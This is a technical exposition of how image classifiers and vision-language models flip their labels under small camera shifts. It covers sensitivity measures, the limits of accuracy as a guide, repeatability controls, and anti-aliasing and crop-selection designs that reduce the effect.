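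$$S_\alpha = \tfrac12\left\| \left(\frac{p}{\max p}\right)^{\alpha}-\left(\frac{p'}{\max p'}\right)^{\alpha}\right\|_1$$

Here p and p′ are the two lists of probabilities, and the double bars mean that the absolute differences are added up. The tester picks α. The one-pixel flip in image 4 scores 0.04 when α is 1 and 0.98 when α is 100. As α grows without limit, the score for any flip approaches 1.

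### Entropy of the answers

Rosenfeld and colleagues collect all the answers for one image, including the answer for the original, and calculate their entropy:

$$H_i=-\sum_{a} q_a\log_2 q_a$$

where q<sub>a</sub> is the share of the collected answers that are a. Entropy is 0 when all the answers agree. With two labels it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when they split evenly. Each of the four unstable images in the table has three answers of one kind and one of the other, which gives 0.81 bits, and the average over all ten images is 0.32 bits.

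Entropy can rank images by how unstable they are, but it ignores which answer came first. Image 4 flips on one shift and image 9 on all three, yet both have an entropy of 0.81. Entropy also works properly only when the model must choose from fixed answers. If a model replies "two" to one copy and "a pair" to another, the entropy rises although the meaning has not changed. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore used questions with a few possible answers, or told the model to reply with a single word or phrase.

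### The slope at the start of the shift

Real cameras also move by fractions of a pixel. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure how fast the output changes at the moment the shift begins. For a shift of t pixels, the Lie derivative of a network f is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\lim_{t\to 0}\frac{T'_{-t}\,f(T_t x)-f(x)}{t}$$

T′<sub>−t</sub> undoes the shift in the output. If the output is a map of which pixels belong to the cow, the map should move with the picture, so the formula moves it back before comparing. If the output is a list of label probabilities, there is nothing to move back, and the Lie derivative is the ordinary slope of the probabilities against the size of the shift. To get one number for a network, Gruver and colleagues square the length of this slope, divide by the number of outputs d and average over images:

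$$\mathrm{LEE}(f)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\|\mathcal{L}f(x)\|^2}{d}$$

They call this the local equivariance error, and they calculate the slope with the kind of software that computes gradients during training. The invented table has only whole-pixel steps, so here the change over the first pixel approximates the slope. Averaging the squares of these ten changes gives 0.0083, which corresponds to a typical slope of about 0.09 per pixel.

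The slope at the starting point doesn't always predict what happens at larger shifts. The probability for image 5 doesn't change over the first pixel, then drops sharply at the second. Images 3 and 9 both start with a slope of 0.20 per pixel, but the prediction for image 3 never flips, while the prediction for image 9 flips immediately. Gruver and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is local. They compared it with two measures that use shifts of up to 10 pixels and found similar trends across 410 networks, so it seems informative about larger shifts on average, if not for a particular image.

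The slope also picks up errors that tests that use whole-pixel shifts can miss. Many layers of a network perform the same arithmetic at every pixel, so shifting the picture by exactly one pixel shifts their output by one pixel too. This isn't exactly true for a half-pixel shift because of aliasing, the distortion that comes from sampling fine detail too coarsely.

Some networks output an embedding, which is a list of numbers summarising the picture. Almost any shift changes these numbers a little, so the tester has to decide how much change counts. Shifman and Weiss use the embedding to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class, and they count a flip if shifting the original picture changes the match.

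### How the margin limits flips

The margin is the gap between the network's top score and the runner-up. For the original of image 6, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Suppose that no score can change by more than L for each pixel of shift. After s pixels, the top score has fallen by at most Ls and the runner-up has risen by at most Ls, so the gap has shrunk by at most 2Ls. The label therefore holds as long as

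$$s<\frac{\text{margin}}{2L}$$

The probabilities for image 6 change by no more than 0.1 per pixel. If that also holds between the tested positions, its label cannot change for any shift below 0.4 / (2 × 0.1) = 2 pixels. In the table, the label changes at a shift of three pixels.

L is known as a Lipschitz constant. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves the same margin/(2L) rule for changes to an image's pixel values, and shows that the rule can't be improved if only L is known about the network. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) uses √2 instead of 2, because its L limits the combined change in all the scores rather than the change in each one. Neither result applies directly to a moving camera, because their L is the change in score per unit of change in the pixel values. Even a one-pixel shift alters most of those values, so an engineer has to work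 out a separate L per pixel of shift.

A large margin does not by itself make a prediction robust to shifts. Image 5 has a margin of 0.80, twice that of image 6, but its prediction flips at a smaller shift because its probability falls by 0.70 between the first and second pixel of shift. L is therefore at least 0.7, so the rule can guarantee the prediction only for shifts below 0.57 pixels. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with built-in limits on L, concludes that a large margin is no evidence of robustness unless L is known and small.

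*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) studied tiny rounding differences inside a language model, which never changed the gap between the top two scores, or margin, by more than 0.086. All 62 flips came from the 4.3% of decisions where the margin was below 0.05. When the disturbance is this small, the margin is an excellent guide to which answers are at risk. But when Jung and colleagues slightly changed the pictures they gave vision-language models, the margin on the original picture barely predicted flips. The chance of a flip stayed between 48% and 60% whether the margin was large or small. One likely reason is that these models write out their reasoning first, so changing one early word can lead to a different conclusion.

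An engineer can't establish L by testing either. The steepest change in a set of tests shows only that L is at least that large, because the output could change faster between two tested positions.

### What accuracy says about flips

The network in the table labels eight of the ten original images correctly, and its accuracy is still 80% after a shift of one, two or three pixels. But after each shift, two of the ten labels differ from the ones given to the originals. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that shifting makes no difference.

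The reason is simple counting. Sort all pairs by whether the network labels the original correctly (R for right, W for wrong) and whether it labels the shifted copy correctly. The correct label is the same for both, since a small shift doesn't turn a cow into an elephant. If a is the accuracy on the originals and b is the accuracy on the copies,

$$a=RR+RW,\qquad b=RR+WR,\qquad F=RW+WR+WW'$$

RW is the share of pairs that go from right to wrong, and WR is the share that go from wrong to right. WW′ is the share with two different wrong labels, which requires at least three possible labels.

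The change in accuracy is a − b = RW − WR, the difference between the shares of the two kinds of flip. The flip rate F includes the sum of these shares, which can't be smaller than their difference, so F is at least |a − b|.

For the upper limit, note that every flip involves at least one wrong answer, because two correct answers would be the same. The flip rate therefore can't exceed the error rate on the originals plus the error rate on the copies:

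$$|a-b|\ \le\ F\ \le\ \min\{1,\ (1-a)+(1-b)\}$$

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove the upper limit on how often two networks can disagree when given the same image, and conclude that this disagreement cannot be inferred from test accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two networks that are 90% and 91% accurate, which can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of images.

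| Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on shifted copies | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 85% | 10% | 20% |
| 99% | 99% | 0% | 2% |
| 99.95% | 99.95% | 0% | 0.1% |

If a network scores 90% both before and after a shift, the flip rate is 0% if it makes exactly the same mistakes both times, and 20% if it gets a completely different tenth of the images wrong after the shift. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% means that at least 10% of the labels flipped, but steady accuracy puts a tight limit on the flip rate only when it is nearly perfect. The hypothetical specification in the previous section allowed one flip in a thousand pairs. Accuracy alone could guarantee that only if it averaged at least 99.95% across the originals and the shifted copies.

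In real tests too, answers that become wrong are largely offset by answers that become right. Wani and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, multiple-choice questions about pictures, then repeated them with the pictures cyclically shifted by up to 16 pixels. Out of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell only from 61.7% to 61.4%, although 4.7% of the answers had moved between right and wrong. Some others changed from one wrong answer to another. When the researchers shrank the pictures slightly, 95 answers became wrong and 106 became right, so accuracy rose even though the model's answer changed on at least 201 of 3,493 pictures.

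Flips from wrong to right should count toward sensitivity, even though they are improvements. When a camera vibrates, no position is the original, and a label that becomes correct as the camera moves left becomes wrong again when it moves back. Any program that uses the output receives both changes.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ a lot in how often their answers flip. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was 93% accurate and Claude Opus 4.8 was 92% accurate, but Claude Opus 4.8 had more than twice as many unstable images.

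Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. A network that labels every image "cow" scores perfectly on every stability measure above. Accuracy guarantees stability only when it is perfect or nearly perfect, because two sets of nearly perfect answers must agree in almost every case.

The two measures are still useful together, because they let an engineer put a lower limit on accuracy on the shifted copies with correct labels only for the originals. Since |a − b| can't exceed F, accuracy on the copies is at least a − F. If a network is 95% accurate on the originals and flips on 1% of pairs, it must be at least 94% accurate on the copies.

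### Small rates over many frames

A flip rate of 2% produces frequent label changes in video. If a camera records 30 frames a second and an object's label differs in 2% of consecutive frame pairs, the expected number of flips is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 per second, or 36 a minute. For ten objects in view, it is six per second. In the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact in the Tempe crash, a camera system with this frame rate and flip rate would be expected to change its label for the pedestrian about three times.

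These expected numbers are the same whether or not the flips are independent, but the chance of a period without flips depends on it. If flips were independent, the chance of no flips in five seconds would be 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. In practice they tend to cluster, so predictions for some objects flip constantly while those for others never do.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' results show how strong the clustering can be. They made 27 altered versions of each picture, and about 7% of the answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B differed from the answer for the original. If every version had an independent 7% chance of a flip, the share of pictures with at least one would be

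$$1-0.93^{27}\approx 0.86$$

The actual share of affected pictures was 36%, so the answer for each one flipped on about five of its 27 versions on average. Some versions, such as a 30-degree rotation or a line of text across the middle, were much harsher than a small camera movement, but shifts alone followed the same pattern. About 6% of answers changed over eight cyclic shifts. If those flips were independent, they would have affected 39% of pictures, but they affected 17%.

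Clustering means that most scenes are safer than the average suggests and some are much worse. The average is a reasonable summary for a vehicle that passes thousands of scenes, but the reliability of a camera bolted above one machine in a factory depends on whether its scene is one of the bad ones.

Confirming a low flip rate also takes a lot of testing. A network with a true flip rate of one in a thousand has about a 5% chance of producing no flips in 3,000 independent pairs (0.999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.05). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 independent pairs with no flips. Because flips cluster, shifted copies of one photograph are not independent, so the tester needs about 3,000 different photographs.

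### Would a more varied test set be enough?

Someone might object that the problem is the test set. If it showed each scene from many camera positions, sensitivity to the camera would show up as wrong answers, and high accuracy would rule it out.

Suppose engineers photograph 100 scenes from ten camera positions each and test two networks on the 1,000 pictures. Network A labels 90 scenes correctly from every position and gives each of the other ten the same wrong label every time. Network B labels every scene correctly from nine positions and incorrectly from the tenth. Both are 90% accurate. Network A's label for a scene never changes between positions, so its flip rate is 0%. Network B gives different labels for 9 of the 45 possible pairs of positions in each scene, so its flip rate is 20%, and no scene gets the same label from all ten positions.

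The varied test set contains all the information needed to tell these networks apart, but accuracy doesn't use it. Accuracy is the fraction of outputs that match the correct label, calculated without comparing outputs for the same scene from different positions. To see how the networks differ, the engineers have to group the pictures by scene and compare the answers within each group, which is a flip measurement.

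The objection is correct about large effects, and collecting such pictures is worthwhile. If a small turn of the camera ruined a network's performance, its accuracy on a varied test set would fall noticeably.

Network B works better for a program that takes a majority vote over the ten positions. Such a program would label all 100 scenes correctly with network B and only 90 with network A. But a program that acts on each frame as it arrives will get errors in every scene with network B. The two networks need different fixes, and engineers can't tell from a 90% score which kind they have.

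### Repeating the unchanged image

Every measure so far assumes that a network gives the same answer when it receives the same image twice. Ordinary image classifiers do, apart from small rounding differences, but vision-language models often don't, because many of them choose each word at random according to its probability.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question about an image 90% of the time, whether or not the image is shifted. The chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%. A tester who ran the original and the shifted copy once each would, on average, report a flip rate of 18% for a model with no sensitivity to shifts. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to run the unchanged image repeatedly as a control and measure how often the answer changes.

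Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word, removes most of the randomness, but not always all of it. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes requests from several users in a batch. The size of the batch can alter the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks.

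Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured this effect in a small language model. The model's top choice changed in 62 of 32,640 cases (0.19%) when they moved the same inputs from a batch of one to a batch of 32. It never changed when they repeated the inputs one at a time. They call this repeat "not optional" because without it they could not have attributed the 62 changes to batching. Small rates per word add up over a long answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the written answers differed in at least one place between the two batch sizes before they applied their remedy.

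The control has to match the conditions of the real test. In one of the models tested, batching changed the scores in about 55% of cases when inputs were 256 tokens (word fragments) long, but in none at 512 tokens. A tester who ran the control only on the longer inputs would wrongly conclude that the model was perfectly repeatable.

Studies of vision-language models deal with randomness in different ways. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched off random sampling unless they stated otherwise. Wani and colleagues counted flips using the option to which the model gave the highest probability, rather than generated text. Jung and colleagues processed one image at a time with fixed settings, and when they repeated one complete experiment, they reproduced all 1,040 outputs exactly. The researchers describe these precautions for models they could run themselves. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 run on their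 makers' servers, so chance may account for some of their flips.

If the randomness can't be removed, the tester can estimate how much of the flip rate it explains. Let p<sub>a</sub> be the chance of answer a for the original and q<sub>a</sub> the chance for the shifted copy. Let D be the rate at which one run on each image disagrees, and let C<sub>0</sub> and C<sub>1</sub> be the rates at which two runs on the same image disagree, for the original and the copy respectively. Then

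$$D-\frac{C_0+C_1}{2}=\frac12\sum_a (p_a-q_a)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero exactly when the shift leaves the chance of every answer unchanged. Both controls are necessary. Suppose the chance of "yes" rises from 70% to 90% after a shift. The original and the copy disagree 34% of the time, while two runs on the original disagree 42% of the time. Subtracting only the original's control would give a flip rate of minus 8%, but a rate can't be negative. The copy's own control is 18%, so the two controls average 30%, and subtracting that average from 34% leaves an excess of 4 percentage points.

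That excess looks small for a 20-point change in probability, so running each image many times and comparing the answers directly is often clearer. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this for text, collecting ten answers to each version of a medical question. It uses a statistical test to check whether the answers to the altered question differ from the original answers by more than repeated sampling would produce. Multiple-choice questions make such comparisons easy because, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, each answer is a single letter.

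With a real camera, the control requires two photographs from exactly the same position, because electrical noise in the sensor changes the pixel values even when nothing has moved.

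## Why networks react to one-pixel shifts, and how designs reduce it

In theory, shifting a picture should hardly change a convolutional network's output. In a convolution, the network slides a small filter (a grid of perhaps 3 by 3 numbers) over the picture and records how strongly the pixels at each position match it, producing a feature map. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, so does the map. Many networks then average each map into a single number before assigning a label, and an average doesn't depend on where the values are. Azulay and Weiss trace this expectation to Fukushima, whose 1980s design inspired modern convolutional networks and who wrote that a shift in position would not affect the final layer at all.

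That reasoning is correct for a network that does nothing else, but practical networks also subsample their maps, for example by keeping every second position in each direction. Subsampling breaks the invariance, but it greatly reduces computation. A network that halves the width and height of its maps five times turns a picture 224 pixels wide into maps 7 positions wide, with about a thousandth as many positions to process.

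### A single bright pixel

An image might be a row of eight pixels, numbered 0 to 7, with one pixel set to 1 and the rest to 0. The network keeps only the even-numbered pixels and adds their values.

| Step | Bright pixel at position 4 | Bright pixel at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep even positions | 0, 0, 1, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |
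| Blur the original row instead | 0, 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, 0 | 0, 0, ¼, ½, ¼, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep even positions of the blurred row | 0, 0, ½, 0 (sum ½) | 0, ¼, ¼, 0 (sum ½) |
| Subtract 0.3 and set negatives to 0 | 0, 0, 0.2, 0 (sum 0.2) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |

Without blurring, a one-pixel shift makes the bright pixel disappear from the downsampled output. Blurring first with the weights (¼, ½, ¼) keeps the output's sum the same after the shift, because each pixel then puts half of its value on even positions and half on odd ones, wherever it started.

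The last row shows how a later step undoes this repair. Networks apply a nonlinear function after most filters, commonly the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, the ReLU keeps part of the single ½ but removes both ¼s, so the two sums differ again. Azulay and Weiss give similar examples with a wider blur and with a theoretically perfect one.

The damage depends on how the size of the shift compares with the step between filter positions. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Mouton, Myburgh and Davel (2021) slide a filter along a row in steps of two pixels. The outputs add up to 2 for the original row, 4 after a one-pixel shift and 2 again after a two-pixel shift. Shifts that are multiples of the step are harmless because the filter still lands on the same parts of the pattern. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant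 CNNs* (2026) reports the same pattern in full networks, where accuracy peaks when the shift matches the subsampling step and dips in between.

When a network subsamples repeatedly, the steps multiply. Azulay and Weiss put the combined step of the popular network InceptionResNetV2 at 60 pixels. The network can be exactly invariant only to shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, which make up one in 3,600 of all whole-pixel shifts.

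### The sampling theorem

The vanishing pixel is an example of aliasing, the same effect that makes wheels appear to turn backwards in films. It happens because the samples are too far apart to catch the pixel reliably. By the Shannon–Nyquist sampling theorem, the sampling rate must be at least twice the highest frequency in the signal to rule out aliasing. So if a network keeps every second position of a map, the map must not contain any pattern that repeats more often than once every four pixels.

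Azulay and Weiss use this theorem to show when subsampling is harmless. They call a feature map r "shiftable" if the kept positions x<sub>i</sub> contain enough information to reconstruct every other position x:

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$$

B is a fixed curve for interpolating between samples. They then prove that if a map is shiftable, the sum over its kept positions does not change when the picture shifts. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

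$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

K is the same for every kept position. The left-hand side is the sum over the full map. A shift only rearranges the map's values, so this sum stays constant, and the sum over the kept positions must stay constant too.

The result extends to some images in which different parts move by different amounts, as when a camera moves sideways past a post in front of a wall. The sum still holds if each feature responds only to part of a region that moves as one piece. It fails for features that straddle the edge of the post, and it doesn't cover the strip of wall that the movement reveals.

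Each feature map has to be shiftable, but the ReLU can make a shiftable map unshiftable by adding sharp corners, which contain high frequencies. A network that never subsamples avoids this problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10's tiny images, and it was perfectly invariant while matching the roughly 80% accuracy of a similar network that did subsample. They considered this infeasible for larger images because it would need too much computation.

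### Why training on shifted pictures is not enough

A network could in principle learn to ignore shifts. Engineers train most image classifiers on random crops of each photograph, so the same object appears at many positions. This is called data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images to the training data.

Azulay and Weiss argue that networks trained this way become invariant only for pictures similar to the ones they trained on. The training doesn't reward them for ignoring shifts in other pictures, and photographers tend to frame a given subject in similar ways. Almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a close-up with the dog's face in the middle. A network can learn to handle shifted close-ups without learning to handle a small terrier in the corner of a street scene.

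In one test, 1,000 pictures were scored by their similarity to the ten closest training images. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the label on the most similar pictures, but changed it on nearly 30% of the least similar ones. This difference could arise only because pictures unlike the training images are harder, which makes the network less confident and its label easier to flip. Confidence did predict stability in the test, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

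Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images. Its predicted label stayed the same for 97.8% of test images when they were shifted. When they turned the test images upside down and applied the same kind of shifts, this fell to 84.9%, so the network had not learned a general rule about shifts.

Shifman and Weiss found that one-pixel shifts often changed the embeddings of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two large networks trained on enormous collections of pictures. Some researchers had hoped that much larger training sets would solve the problem. For a camera on a machine, the practical lesson is to train on pictures from that machine, ideally including views from slightly different camera positions. This should help with familiar scenes but is not guaranteed to help with unfamiliar ones.

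### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, applied the standard remedy from signal processing, blurring a signal before sampling it. Earlier designers had mostly avoided this because max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, gave better accuracy than averaging. Zhang noticed that max-pooling combines two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and that a blur can be inserted between them.

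For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max-pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a one-pixel shift it gives 1, 1, 1, 1, so the sum rises from 2 to 4. With the blur, the result is ½, 1, ½, 1 before the shift and ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾ after it, and the sum is 3 both times.

On ImageNet, the strongest of Zhang's three blurs raised the consistency of ResNet50 (one minus its flip rate) by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the network's depth raised it by only 0.6 points. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur, even though blurring discards information. The blur also helped with changes other than shifts. On short clips with gradual changes in noise, brightness, tilt and other properties, the label flipped between 6.9% of consecutive frames, down from 7.9%.

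Blurring requires little computation but only partly solves the problem. When Azulay and Weiss shrank photographs and placed them inside a larger black frame, a one-pixel shift still changed the blurred networks' labels about 15% of the time. Stronger blurring can also reduce accuracy. In Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10 with shifted training pictures, the widest blur raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8% but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%. Mouton and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they enlarged the pooling windows. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) tries to reduce this trade-off with a module that adapts the blur to each part of the picture.

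Smoothing can provide a guarantee, though a weaker one than invariance. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, built every filter from smooth bell-shaped curves and their derivatives. They proved that for a shift of s pixels, the output F obeys

$$|F(T_sI)-F(I)|\le C\,|s|$$

where I is the image and T<sub>s</sub>I is the shifted copy. C is a limit on the change per pixel of shift, which is what the margin rule in the previous section needs. Unfortunately, their formula for C in a single layer grows with the number of positions in the feature map, so for a real photograph it would probably be far too large to rule out a flip.

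### Choosing the grid from the picture

Chaman and Dokmanić took a different approach, called adaptive polyphase sampling. In the bright-pixel example, the choice of even positions is arbitrary, since the odd positions would work equally well. Shifting the picture by one pixel swaps the contents of the two grids. Their method computes the energy of each grid (the sum of its squared values) and keeps the grid with the most energy. In two dimensions, there are four grids to choose from.

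The method always keeps the grid that contains the bright pixel, so the sum is 1 at either position. Subtracting 0.3 and applying the ReLU leaves 0.7 in both cases. The kept values are identical apart from their position, so a nonlinear function can't make them differ.

Even before training, the resulting networks are exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, apart from rare ties in energy. On ImageNet, ResNet-18's consistency rose from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the CIFAR-10 images upside down, these networks stayed 100% consistent, unlike the blurred and augmented networks.

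*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026) also bases the sampling on the picture. The method locates a reference point in each feature map and centres a set of smooth curves on it before summarising the map. It reached 100% consistency on three collections of small images, and the paper's theorem covers the same kind of shift.

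These methods don't extend to the fractional shifts that real cameras produce. A half-pixel shift creates values that were not in any of the original grids, so there is no matching grid to choose.

### Removing aliasing altogether

The network in *Alias-Free Convnets* handles fractional shifts by dealing with the nonlinear functions as well as the subsampling. The ReLU has a sharp corner, which creates arbitrarily high frequencies, and no finite grid can hold them all. A polynomial creates only a limited range. Squaring a wave, for instance, doubles its frequency and goes no further:

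$$\cos^2(\omega x)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos(2\omega x)$$

The network therefore replaces the usual nonlinear function with a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², where the coefficients are learned. Before applying this function, it moves the map to a finer grid that can represent the new frequencies. Afterward, it filters out the frequencies that the original grid can't represent and returns the map to that grid. The network also uses an exact filter before subsampling and rescales all positions in a layer by the same amount, since rescaling each position separately would add another nonlinear step.

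The guarantee covers cyclic shifts of any size, including fractions of a pixel, provided the image contains no detail too fine for its pixel grid. Camera lenses nearly ensure this by blurring the image slightly before it reaches the sensor, but in-camera processing can add sharp detail back.

The feature maps in an alias-free network also shift with the image, which should help in drawing bounding boxes. After a half-pixel shift, its maps matched almost perfectly once realigned, while those in the unmodified and adaptive-grid networks differed by more than 50% on average in every layer.

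The alias-free network is about one percentage point less accurate and needs much more computation. Training took five times as long, and processing one picture took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. But if an adversary may choose the worst half-pixel shift, it is the most accurate of the three networks, labeling 81.0% of pictures correctly, compared with 79.7% for the adaptive grid and 73.7% for the unmodified network.

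### Vision transformers

Many newer networks, including DINOv2, are vision transformers. They cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and combine information across patches through a process called attention. They subsample less often inside the network, so aliasing might seem less of a concern.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting a picture into 16-pixel patches is the same as applying a filter and keeping every 16th position, which is very coarse subsampling in one step. When the picture moves sideways by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels and gains one from its neighbour. Shifman and Weiss attribute the swings in DINOv2's confidence to the patches.

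Other parts of the design add to the problem. Vision transformers usually attach a position code to each patch, so an object that crosses into the next patch gets a different code. Standard attention compares every patch with every other and passes the scores through a nonlinear function. Transformers also rescale each patch separately.

Michaeli and Soudry changed all of these. They replaced the single cut with a series of gentler, filtered steps, dropped the position codes and rescaled all patches together. They also started from XCiT, an existing transformer that compares channels (the separate feature maps) instead of patches. It bases its attention on sums such as

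$$A_{ij}=\sum_n K_i(n)\,Q_j(n)$$

where K<sub>i</sub> and Q<sub>j</sub> are two maps computed from the picture and n runs over all positions. When the picture shifts, both maps shift together. The sum then contains the same products in a different order, so A stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry prove that this also holds for fractional shifts.

They kept the usual nonlinear function, applied on a finer grid, because replacing it with polynomials reduced a small version's accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. Their network is therefore very nearly invariant, but lacks the exact guarantee of the alias-free convolutional network. The table compares the two designs with their unmodified and adaptive-grid versions on ImageNet, using cyclic shifts.

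| Network | Accuracy | Same label after a whole-pixel shift | Same label after a half-pixel shift | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt (convolutional), unmodified | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% | 84 hours |
| ConvNeXt, adaptive grid | 82.1% | 100% | 93.2% | 93 hours |
| ConvNeXt, alias-free | 81.0% | 100% | 100% | 418 hours |
| XCiT-Small (transformer), unmodified | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% | 69 hours |
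| XCiT-Small, adaptive grid | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% | 98 hours |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 487 hours |

The alias-free transformer loses almost no accuracy, but it takes seven times as long to train as the unmodified version. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of this slowdown to conversions to and from the frequency domain, which current graphics processors handle inefficiently. Faster software could reduce the extra training time.

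Engineers who can't retrain a large transformer could instead run it several times on each picture. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) runs an unmodified network with the patch grid in four positions, half a patch apart, then realigns and averages the outputs. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, this raised the standard overlap score from 52.9 to 53.5 and processing time from 21 to 88 milliseconds per picture. Averaging over ordinary whole-pixel shifts scored 53.2 in about the same time, so about half of the small gain seems to come from averaging in general. The method doesn't guarantee stability, because it tries only four of the 256 possible positions of a 16-pixel patch grid.

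### Why a cyclic guarantee does not cover a turning camera

All the exact guarantees so far are for cyclic shifts. Their proofs assume that the shifted picture contains the same information in a new place, but a turning camera brings new columns of the scene into view.

Chaman and Dokmanić explain that the small differences a single new column makes near the border can grow and spread across the picture from layer to layer, enough to break invariance even in a network that doesn't subsample. The adaptive grid is also chosen by comparing energies across the whole picture, so if two grids are nearly tied, a bright object at the edge can change the choice. When Chaman and Dokmanić used ordinary zero padding (a border of zeros around the picture) and shifts that pushed some content out of view, consistency for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 95.1%, compared with 90.8% for an unmodified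 network.

The way a network handles image borders has to suit the expected shift. *UNet-AF* (2026) applies alias-free design to a network that outputs whole images. It uses filters that wrap around the edges for cyclic shifts and zero padding for realistic ones.

Alias-free designs reduce sensitivity to realistic shifts but don't eliminate it. Michaeli and Soudry's alias-free transformer kept more of its accuracy under the worst realistic shift than any of the five other transformers they compared it with. Shifman and Weiss tested the alias-free convolutional network with realistic one-pixel shifts. Its worst-case stability was 97% for labels and 90% when they used its embedding to find the most similar picture, so an adversary could change the match for one picture in ten.

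No design can make a useful network keep its label after every one-pixel shift. Suppose a photograph of an elephant is placed beside one of a cow, each 224 pixels wide, and a 224-pixel window slides from the elephant to the cow. After 224 realistic one-pixel shifts, the window shows only the cow. A network whose label never changed after such a shift would give the cow the same label as the elephant. Any two pictures can be joined this way, so the network would give every picture the same label. Designers can only make label changes rare in the pictures that matter.

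### Robust Inference by Crop Selection

Shifman and Weiss offer a guarantee of this kind, in the form of a probability. Their method, Robust Inference by Crop Selection, works with any existing classifier and needs no retraining. For a picture n pixels on a side:

1. Consider every possible crop of k by k pixels, where k is smaller than n.
2. Give each crop a score that depends only on the pixels inside it.
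3. Discard any crop that lies at the edge of the range or scores lower than one of its eight neighbours.
4. Pass the highest-scoring remaining crop to the classifier and use its output.

If the picture shifts by a pixel, the selected crop is usually still there, one pixel to the side. Its pixels and score are unchanged, so the classifier receives the same input. The score doesn't have to identify the object. One version of it multiplies the crop's pixels by fixed random numbers, adds up the results and takes the remainder after a division. The other uses a simple filter that responds to bright or dark blobs.

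The theorem assumes that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop. Under that assumption, the chance that an adversary can change the output with a realistic shift of up to Δ pixels is at most

$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

The proof is a counting argument. With n = 224 and k = 140, a crop can start at 85 positions in each direction. If an adversary can shift the picture by one pixel either way, the shifted copies contain 87 × 87 = 7,569 different crops between them. Of these, 83 × 83 = 6,889 appear in every copy. If the highest-scoring of the 7,569 crops is one of these 6,889, every copy selects it and the adversary fails. The chance of this is 6,889 / 7,569, or 91.0%.

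Worst-case stability is at least this high, and it can be higher because a good classifier often gives the same answer for two different crops. Shifman and Weiss tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed fully in view. The table shows the results for the random score and one-pixel shifts. "Stable match" means the most similar picture, as measured by the network's embedding, never changed.

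| Network | Accuracy without / with the method | Stable label without / with | Stable match without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% / 82.7% | 93% / 99% | 62% / 95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% / 78.1% | 94% / 98% | 66% / 94% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% / 67.8% | 85% / 98% | 57% / 95% |

DINOv2 becomes much more stable but loses about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. ConvNeXt-L loses more than five points, probably because its accuracy depends more on having the whole picture. A 140-pixel crop contains 39% of the area of a 224-pixel picture.

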